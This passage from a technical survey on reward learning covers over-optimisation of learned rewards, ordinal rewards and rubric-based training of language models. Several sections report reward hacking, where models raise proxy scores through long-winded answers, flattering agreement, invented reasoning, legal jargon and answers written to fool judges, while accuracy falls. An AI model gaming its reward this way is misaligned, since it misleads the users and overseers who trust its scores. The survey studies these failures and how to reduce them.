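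Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the most popular methods for training language models explore passively. They sample answers from the current model and rely on chance to produce good ones. Suppose the ideal model would give a certain answer half the time and the original model gives it once in a million tries. The ratio between those probabilities is 500,000, and in bad cases a passive method may need feedback on about that many answers. Methods that deliberately search for informative answers can need far less feedback. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, these methods still have to draw about as many samples from the model, so they don't save computation.

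### Judges who are wrong in the same way

These methods assume that a judge's mistakes are random and average out. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study what happens when they don't. In each of *K* attempts, *M* judges compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each judge's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each judge these differences sum to at most ω over the *K* attempts. Shi and colleagues define regret as the total shortfall in the agent's chance of winning the ideal judge's comparison.

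Their algorithm has a regret of about

√(K/M) + ω

ignoring constants and logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 attempts, four judges and ω at 20, this comes to 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 judges it falls to 10 + 20 = 30. More judges reduce the first term, which comes from random mistakes, but not the second. If every judge is off by one percentage point in every attempt, ω is 100 after 10,000 attempts and keeps growing in proportion to their number. Ten thousand teachers who all slightly overrate a lively lesson can therefore mislead the tutor as much as four do.

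The algorithm gives less weight to attempts for which its estimates are still uncertain, which stops early errors from spreading. An algorithm that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can have a regret of about ω√K, or 2,000 in the example. Like Wang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues assume a known link function.

### Pursuing a learned score too far

The main criticism of learned rewards is that an agent eventually exploits the errors in them. Training raises the score, and at first the agent's work improves too, but beyond some point the work gets worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

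Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the small models' scores and measured how the gold score changed. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

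They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely it is to give them than the old model was. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

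where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. To see the shape of the first curve, take α as 1 and β as 0.25. The gold score rises until *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. It then falls, and at *d* = 4 it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues had fitted the best-of-n formula to values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem less severe, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

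Random errors alone don't explain the fall. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high score favours high noise as well as high quality. Quality then improves less than the learned score does, but it never declines. A decline requires something like large errors on rare answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent. The reward model correctly ranks the first above the second, so it looks reliable on common answers, but it gives its highest score to the third because of an irrelevant feature. Average quality starts at 0.743. Under strong enough optimisation, the model gives only the third answer and average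 quality falls to 0.4.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with another language model judging the answers. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the answers can start to get worse before training has gone through the data once. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. It lists long-winded answers, flattering agreement and invented reasoning among the ways models raise their scores.

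The pattern also appears in recent work on legal reasoning, where answers can be checked. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on a proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

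The true reward doesn't always decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that gives every answer three points too many is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showing that the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the kind of behaviour that optimisation pushes towards.

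### How far to optimise, and what else helps

The simplest remedy is to stop early, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how early. They imagine answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average improvement over the original model can't exceed

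σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution is only slightly better than the best of a few. If *p* is 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. The formula also suggests a stopping rule, which is to let *K* grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller *K* wastes some of the judges' work, and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

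Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large reward model in place of human judges. The best achievable improvement grew much as predicted, even when random mistakes had changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest model they trained on clean labels, the predicted curve explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line. But a curve in ln M, without the square root, fitted almost as well, so the evidence for rapidly diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They also located each peak from the gold score, which an engineer can't do when the task has no score.

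Many engineers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent moves away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Correcting for the length of answers removes one known bias, but in the 2024 experiments with DPO-like methods it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, deals with the cause more directly, since people can see what the agent has started to do and mark it down. This won't help when the behaviour also fools the judges, as happened with the robot hand. OpenAI fixed that case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

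Another approach is pessimism, in which an engineer trains several reward models and gives a low score to any answer on which they disagree, or subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every score. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced the damage, though one concluded that combining reward models did not eliminate it. Pessimism also works against exploration, because it lowers scores for uncertainty, whereas UCB adds a bonus. The bonus makes sense while a judge can check the results, because a mistaken high score then leads to a comparison that corrects it. Without a judge, the same bonus sends the agent to situations where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. If researchers then rank exploration methods by average learned reward, the top-ranked method may be the one that is best at finding the reward model's mistakes.

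## The view that order alone is enough

A master tanner may be able to say which of two hides is better but not by how much. A reward model fitted to the tanner's choices would still put a number on each difference, and an agent trained on that model would exploit any errors in those numbers. Supporters of the fourth view would leave out the numbers and train the agent only on the order.

In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) argue that ranking outcomes is quick and intuitive, whereas choosing numbers for them is slow and biases what the agent learns. An agent can still exploit a wrong ranking, but Zap and colleagues think a designer can correct a ranking more easily than a set of numbers. Three outcomes can be ranked in only six ways (ignoring ties), while the numerical gaps between them can be set in infinitely many ways.

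### Counting tiers

An *ordinal reward* is a tier instead of an amount. For the hospital, death is the bottom tier, no change the middle one and recovery the top one. The agent counts how often each action has led to each tier. To compare actions *a* and *b*, it estimates the chance that a random outcome of *a* is in a higher tier than a random outcome of *b*, counting a tie as half a win:

P(a beats b) = P(a's tier is higher) + ½·P(the tiers are the same)

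Of every 100 patients, the hospital's cautious method A left 80 unchanged and 20 recovered. Under its bold method B, 15 died, 40 were unchanged and 45 recovered. If we draw one patient at random from each method, the chances are:

B's patient does better: 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36

A's patient does better: 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.23

they do equally well: 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.41

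B's score is therefore 0.36 + 0.205, or 0.565, and B wins.

Although nobody has chosen any scores here, the same result can be written as an average of scores. Each outcome's score is its chance of beating that of a random patient given method A, which is 0 for death, 0.4 for no change and 0.9 for recovery. B's patients then average 0.565 and A's average 0.5. Rescaled so that recovery is worth 1, no change is worth 0.44, well below the 0.625 at which the two methods would tie. That 0.44 depends only on how common each outcome is under method A, not on how bad it is to die.

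Other rules that use only the order give different results. Median rules compare the middle patients, and *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) generalises this to patients at any chosen point in the ranking.

| Rule | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing better, ties counted as half | 43.5% | 56.5% | B |
| Median patient | Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither |
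| Patient a tenth of the way up from the worst | Unchanged | Dead | A |
| Patient seven tenths of the way up from the worst | Unchanged | Recovered | B |
| Fewest deaths | 0 | 15 | A |

The order of the outcomes doesn't determine which rule to use. A hospital that refuses to assign scores to them still has to choose a rule, and the method it prefers depends on that rule.

### Ordinal tree search

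Joppen and Fürnkranz base an exploration method on an action's average chance of beating each of the other actions. This average is called the action's *Borda score*, after a voting rule. Their method replaces average reward in UCB with the Borda score and keeps the uncertainty bonus. Because a Borda score always lies between 0 and 1, changing the units of reward doesn't make the bonus too large or too small. Regret, now measured as the shortfall in Borda score, still grows logarithmically.

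An agent that records tiers can compare each new outcome with every earlier one. With ten actions, it has a first estimate of each after ten tries, while a learner told only which of two actions won needs 45 pairings.

Joppen and Fürnkranz also use the rule in *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method of planning by simulation. The program keeps a tree of the moves it has tried. It follows promising moves through the tree, adds a new one, plays random moves for a while, and credits the result to every move on the path. The standard version averages these results, which can make it too cautious. In a game with deadly gaps, a few fatal jumps can pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still, even if most jumps succeed. The ordinal version jumps if jumping leads to a better result than standing still more often than a worse one.

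They compared the two versions and three other programs on seven video games, with four limits on the number of simulated moves, from 250 to 10,000. They tried 36 settings of each search method 40 times on each of the 28 combinations of game and limit, and used the best. The ordinal version had an average rank of 1.6, against 2.5 for the standard version. With 10,000 simulated moves, both always won Whackamole, but the ordinal version scored 72.5 points on average and the standard version 44.4. In Boulderchase, the standard version won 75 per cent of games and the ordinal version 62.5 per cent.

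This is good evidence that order can be enough to play well, but weaker evidence that it is better than numbers. The standard version used a simple scoring system that gave lost, unfinished and won games a third of the scale each, and Joppen and Fürnkranz concede that other scores would probably have improved its results. The comparison also limited simulated moves instead of time, so it did not count the extra time needed to update a Borda score, which took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average.

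### Learning from tiers over many steps

A common learning algorithm, *Q-learning*, estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Zap and colleagues replace this estimate with a list of tier counts, D(s, a), for action *a* in situation *s*:

D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α·[e_i + γ·D(s′, a′) − D(s, a)]

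Here e_i adds one count for the tier just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and α is the learning rate. To choose an action, the agent converts the counts into proportions and compares actions by their chance of doing better. In the "deep" version, a separate neural network predicts the counts for each action.

They tested both versions on two simulated control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm). Without neural networks, the ordinal version learned faster than standard Q-learning on CartPole and more slowly on Acrobot, where the two performed about equally well after 10,000 attempts. With networks, the ordinal and standard versions did about equally well after 1,000 attempts. The ordinal versions took up to about twice as long to run.

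Zap and colleagues then subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100. After 1,000 attempts at Acrobot, the standard network won 60 per cent of the time, while the ordinal one won almost always. The result shows that awkward units or a shifted zero can hurt a standard learner's performance. However, the change kept the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards the same, so it didn't test what happens when a designer gets those relative sizes wrong.

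The update rule also adds up tiers from different steps, which is hard to justify. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) points out that ordinal rewards can't simply be aggregated, because they have no measure of distance between them. Converting counts into proportions also discards how long things lasted. Suppose a short treatment means one painful day in hospital, and a long treatment means five painful days and five tolerable ones. If we ignore discounting, a random day of the long treatment is better than the short treatment's one day half the time and equally bad otherwise. With ties split evenly, the long treatment wins by 75 per cent to 25, despite having four more painful days.

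One reply is to rank whole trajectories instead of steps. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to train language models to plan trips and write research reports. When another model scores such work, the scores of good attempts bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9, and random variation in the scoring can be as large as the differences between attempts. In *ArenaRL*, the judging model instead compares attempts in pairs. It first compares each attempt with a reference attempt, and the results determine the draw for a knockout tournament. For eight attempts, this takes 14 comparisons and worked nearly as well as comparing every pair, which takes 28.

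On travel planning, two other judging models picked the work of the model trained on tournament rankings over a fixed baseline 41.8 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. Two methods that trained on scores achieved 16.4 and 17.2 per cent. But ranking may not explain the whole gap, because the tournament judge was also given each attempt's reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge was given only the final answer.

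ArenaRL also turns the order back into numbers before training. Among *N* attempts, with the best ranked 0,

reward = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

With eight attempts, each step up the ranking adds a seventh of a point, whether it separates two excellent plans or a usable plan from a useless one. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same formula and adds a way of passing the credit down to parts of an attempt. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also start from ordered ratings, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", but fit a numerical reward to them. In all three cases people or models supply only an order, but the agent still learns from numbers.

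### Comparisons that run in a circle

Comparing actions by their chance of doing better may not produce a best action at all. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, give an example with five tiers, which we can apply to three drugs:

| Drug | Tier 1 (worst) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 60% | – | – | 40% |
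| Blue | 30% | – | – | 70% | – |
| Green | – | – | 100% | – | – |

Red beats blue 58 per cent of the time, blue beats green 70 per cent of the time, and green beats red 60 per cent of the time. In medicine, a new drug could likewise beat the standard drug, which had beaten a placebo, and still lose to the placebo. Testing more patients would not remove the circle, because it is in the true probabilities.

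The Borda score breaks the circle by averaging. Red scores 0.49, blue 0.56 and green 0.45, so the agent chooses blue. But if the manufacturer withdraws green, red beats blue. Green, which the agent would never have chosen, therefore determines whether it prefers red or blue. Medians can't run in a circle, because each drug's median depends only on its own results. Here, blue also has the best median. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes prove that circles are impossible in some cases, for instance when there are only two possible outcomes or when every treatment's results are normally distributed.

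### Rare catastrophes

The most serious objection concerns rare disasters. Joppen and Fürnkranz concede that an agent following their basic rule would choose a treatment over no treatment even if it killed 49 patients in 100, as long as the other 51 improved. The rule counts each death as one loss, just as it would count a slightly worse night's sleep. It also gives too little weight to rare successes, so the agent would refuse a lottery ticket with a 49 per cent chance of winning, however cheap the ticket and however large the prize.

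Some medical trials already compare treatments in this way. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025) describe one in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, in which 374 patients received the antibiotic doripenem and 374 received levofloxacin. They sort the patients into five tiers, from alive with no complications down to dead. Based on the counts in each tier, a patient on doripenem has a 51 per cent chance of the better outcome when compared with one on levofloxacin, although one patient on doripenem died and none on levofloxacin did. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, but the example shows how little one death affects the result.

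Hamasaki and colleagues favour ranking outcomes, but they don't rely on the order alone. Alongside the ranking, they recommend a second analysis that gives the best outcome 100 points, death 0 and each tier between them a partial score, and shows which partial scores would change the conclusion. These scores are the same kind of number as *p*, the value the hospital would be asked to put on leaving a patient unchanged.

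Joppen and Fürnkranz propose a different remedy, which is to compare deaths first. Their modified rule discards any treatment with significantly more deaths than the best one, then compares the rest using all the tiers. They tested it on 500 simulated patients at a time, with four treatments:

- one that killed 20 per cent of patients and gave the rest perfect health
- one that killed 80 per cent and gave the rest perfect health
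- no treatment, which left patients with a wellbeing of 0.6
- a mild treatment, which raised it to 0.7

At the settings that gave the highest average wellbeing, the basic ordinal rule led to about 84 deaths and ordinary UCB to about 80, both with an average wellbeing of 0.78. With little exploration, the modified rule led to two to five deaths and an average wellbeing of 0.70. It works only because the designer has added a requirement that avoiding death comes before everything else, which the order of the tiers doesn't imply.

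Strict priority has the opposite fault. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* notes that it lets no number of lower-ranked events outweigh a single higher-ranked one. A patient who has one heart attack counts as worse off than a patient who needs repeated operations for chest pain.

### Best policies without a reward function

A hospital that gives absolute priority to preventing deaths violates the continuity axiom, so no single reward function can express its goal, but it can still have a best policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) prove this in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* for a model they call a *Direct Preference Process*. It consists of the agent's possible observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment whose behaviour may depend on everything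 that has happened so far, and a preference ordering in place of a reward. A policy is optimal if, at every point the agent could reach, no other policy offers a better prospect.

The ordering covers prospects, which are lotteries over trajectories, so it contains much more than a ranking of outcomes. The result counts against the claim that every coherent goal has a reward function, but it doesn't show that a ranking of outcomes is enough.

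Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues add *consistency*, which means that if prospect B is at least as good as prospect A, then a mixture of B with a third prospect is at least as good as a mixture of A with that prospect in the same proportions. Independence also requires the converse. Without the converse, mixing can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

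The proof constructs a plan backwards. It starts at the last step, choosing the action with the best prospect for each possible history up to that point. It then does the same for the step before, taking those later choices as given, and continues back to the start. Consistency ensures that improving what follows one chance event never makes the whole plan worse.

The median rule fails this condition. It ranks the treatment that cures 51 patients in 100 and kills 49 above no treatment, because the median patient recovers. But suppose 40 patients in 100 will die of something else before treatment can begin. With the treatment, about 31 recover and the rest die, so the median patient dies. Without it, 60 survive unchanged, including the median patient. An agent following the rule would therefore plan not to treat, then prefer to treat every patient who survived the wait. The hospital's limit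 on expected deaths also fails, because its ranking of two treatments reversed when only half the patients could be treated.

Colaço Carr and colleagues' main example of a goal that passes is one with an event of unacceptable risk. Let *u* be a number for each trajectory, β a negative number below all of them, and q the probability of the event under a given prospect. (The printed example doesn't say that β must be negative, but it fails otherwise.) The value of the prospect is

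the average of *u*, if q = 0

β·e^q, if q is greater than 0

Suppose the event is the patient's death, *u* is 1 for recovery and 0 for no change, and β is −1.

| Prospect | Value |
|---|---|
| Certain recovery | 1 |
| Certain no change | 0 |
| 99% recovery, 1% death | −1.01 |
| 99% no change, 1% death | −1.01 |

Every prospect has a value, so the ordering is complete and transitive. Independence fails because recovery is better than no change, but the two become equally good when each is mixed with a 1 per cent chance of death. Continuity also fails because no gamble between recovery and death is exactly as good as no change. Such a gamble is worth 1 if death is impossible and less than −1 otherwise. Consistency still holds because mixing in a risk of death produces a tie, not a reversal. An optimal policy therefore exists, even though no reward function expresses the goal. The values in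 the table can't serve as rewards because they belong to whole prospects and are not averages of numbers attached to outcomes.

A drawback of this goal is that it ignores whether survivors recover once some risk of death is unavoidable. Colaço Carr and colleagues' other example avoids this by using a second criterion to break ties, so the hospital could minimise deaths and then, among equally safe policies, maximise recoveries. This second goal satisfies independence and violates only continuity.

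Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study goals of this kind. They represent a catastrophe as (−1, 0) and a safe outcome as (0, u), average each number separately, and compare the second averages only if the first are equal. They prove that, with suitable discounting and a finite set of situations, a single policy is best from every starting point and never needs to choose at random. If the agent instead has a limit on expected deaths, there may be no such policy.

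Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only aims that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

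## The view that written criteria can be scored

People do trade off most of the aims in their work. Teachers, for example, mark essays with a rubric, which lists what a good essay should contain and gives each item some points. The mark is the total of the points the essay earns. The fifth view is that experts can write a rubric for almost any task, and an agent can learn from the total. Someone only has to decide whether a piece of work meets each criterion, rather than score it as a whole.

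Developers now train language models in this way on questions that have no checkable answer. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not medical advice or an explanation of a research field. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on checkable answers as a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, matching the known answer, with a weight of 1.

### From criteria to a score

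An expert or, more often, another language model writes a rubric for each question in advance. A judge model then reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

R = ( Σ_{w_k > 0} w_k·g_k + Σ_{w_k < 0} |w_k|·(1 − g_k) ) / Σ_k |w_k|

where w_k is the weight of criterion *k*, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

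Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller to take. A rubric gives +5 for the correct dose, +3 for saying when to seek medical care and −4 for inventing a source. The first answer gives the correct dose and invents no source, but doesn't say when to seek care. The second gives the correct dose and says when to seek care, but invents a source.

| Weight on inventing a source | Answer one | Answer two | Higher score |
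|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75 | (5 + 3 + 0)/12 = 0.67 | One |
| −2 | (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.70 | (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.80 | Two |

The answers tie when the penalty is 3, which is also the weight for saying when to seek care. So whoever sets the weights decides whether that advice makes up for an invented source, just as the hospital's score for an unchanged patient determined how many recoveries made up for a death.

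Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, subtract the penalties instead, divide by the positive weights alone and raise any negative result to 0. With a penalty of 4, answer one scores 5/8, or 0.625, and answer two scores (8 − 4)/8, or 0.5. The two formulas rank answers to any one question in the same order, apart from ties at 0, but can rank averages over many questions differently. A blank answer to the painkiller question scores 0.33 under the first formula, because it contains nothing invented, and 0 under the second.

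### Learning from a group of answers

To train the model, an engineer has it write several answers to the same question, often eight, and scores each one. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, converts the scores into *advantages*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r_i is the score of answer *i*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

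Suppose a group contains the two painkiller answers and two useless ones that meet no criterion and invent nothing. With a penalty of 4, the scores are 0.75, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, and the advantages are about 1.2, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.0. The answer with the invented source scores above average, so training makes it more likely despite the penalty. Once the model stops giving useless answers, the other answers in its groups will be better, and the same answer will score below average.

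GRPO explores only by sampling different answers from the current model. If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When a program marks answers simply right or wrong, and each of *G* answers is right with probability *p*, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If *p*, the probability of answering a hard question correctly, is 0.1, the chance that all eight answers fail is 43 per cent. A rubric can distinguish between the eight failures because some will meet more criteria than others.

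Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much this matters. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reword questions so that a search system would find passages containing the answer. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as keeping the meaning of the question. Before training, they counted the groups with a usable signal, and afterward they tested the trained models on 9,000 other questions.

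| Reward | Groups with a usable signal | Answer among the top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| A few bands of success | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Finely graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Only about 18 per cent of groups failed on all eight attempts under the found-or-not reward, so in most groups that gave no usable signal, every attempt apparently succeeded. Grading the search result finely gave six times as many groups a usable signal, but the trained model did no better than the original questions, which suggests that a denser reward can still train the wrong behaviour. Adding the rubric hardly changed the number of usable groups but raised the success rate by about two percentage points.

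Two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the system used three passages). However, the graded search result relied on known answers, so the experiment doesn't show what a rubric can do alone.

Partial credit also can't reinforce a good answer that the model never gives. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a method for this problem, RuscaRL, which shows the model the criteria during training and gradually withdraws them.

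### What training on rubrics has achieved

The cleanest gains come from tasks in which a program can check part of the work. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They compared rubrics with a reward for the correct final answer alone, using the same three sets of training questions. Over 15 public benchmarks the untrained model averaged 73.5. Rewarding the final answer raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training set, and rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the model could not have gained simply by pleasing the judge that trained it. (For both methods, the researchers reported whichever saved version did best on these same benchmarks, which makes all the trained scores somewhat flattering.)

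Yu and colleagues rely on the judge's opinion as little as possible. For a criterion such as "gives the time as 3.40", a model copies the time out of the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program checks whether they match. This was possible for about 60 per cent of the criteria in their tests of the judge. They also tested the judge on deliberately bad answers. When answers never stated a conclusion, a model judging alone wrongly gave credit on 15.1 per cent of criteria, compared with 11.5 per cent with the program's help. For answers written to fool the judge, the figures were 21.2 and 18.0 per cent.

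*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides one of the broadest comparisons for work with no checkable answer. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, separately on medicine, writing, dialogue and science. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 39.2 over seven benchmarks before this training and 45.6 after ordinary rubric training. The gain in writing looks real, because two judge models that saw no rubric chose the trained model's work in at least 98 per cent of pairs. But training the model to imitate a set of good answers worked nearly as well overall, with an average of 45.0, and better on the main medical benchmark. The results for medicine were much worse than these averages suggest.

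Marking every answer against every criterion takes a lot of computation. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's written verdicts with a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training with this judge raised another model's rubric score in science from 0.232 to 0.643. An eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. The small judge was trained on verdicts from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. When people checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts from a related data set, they agreed with 90.9 per cent by weight, and most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity.

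### Judges that disagree

Judges can still disagree when a judgement is broken into small questions. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on university chemistry exams that human markers had graded against a rubric. It agreed with the markers on 78.0 per cent of 819 decisions, or 80.7 per cent after seeing five marked examples. They also had two judge models mark research reports from three AI systems. The judges agreed on 78.5 per cent of the criteria, but they disagreed about twice as often on criteria about critical analysis as on those about listing things. Both ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one of them.

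In science, the rubric-free comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed far more disagreement between the two judge models. One chose the untrained model's answers in about 1 per cent of pairs, and the other in about 90 per cent. A researcher with only one of these judges would have been confident about whether training had helped but might have been wrong.

The choice of judge also changes what a model learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same four-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the largest gain was about twice the smallest.

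Averaging two judges didn't help. One pair had produced models scoring 0.296 and 0.338 separately, and their average produced one scoring 0.307. Liu and colleagues then ignored any answer on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale. This removed about 5 per cent of the answers and raised the result to 0.347. With another pair of judges, they also gave more weight to the judge that was surer of its rating. If a judge's probabilities for the ratings from 1 to 5 have variance V, its rating gets the weight

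c = 1 / (1 + V)

The two remedies together reached 0.364, a promising but fragile result. In a smaller test with the first pair of judges, the score was 0.314 when nothing was dropped. Dropping disputed answers raised it to 0.330 with the cut-off at 30 per cent, but lowered it to 0.301 at 25 per cent and 0.273 at 35 per cent. Liu and colleagues also chose the medical cut-off using some of the benchmark's own questions. On a set of hard science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

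Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring disputed answers also has a drawback. If one judge spots a real danger that the other misses, the model learns nothing from that answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to follow complicated instructions, and their results show why a second judge is useful. The model's rubric score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, which could easily have been due to chance.

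### Higher scores for worse answers

A model trained with rubrics, like one trained with a learned reward model, can raise its score while its work gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways this happens. A judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To study the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weaker judge and once with a better one. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how much of the trained model's newly gained credit on the criteria was rejected by all three. With the weaker judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the better judge, it stayed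 between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise. In more than a third of the mistakes, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion.

A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three leading models medical answers that a model wrote before and after training with the better judge. The three models preferred the trained version's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained version's on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

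The probable reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. But this evidence is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rubrics that gave more weight to faults.

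Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the decline during training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

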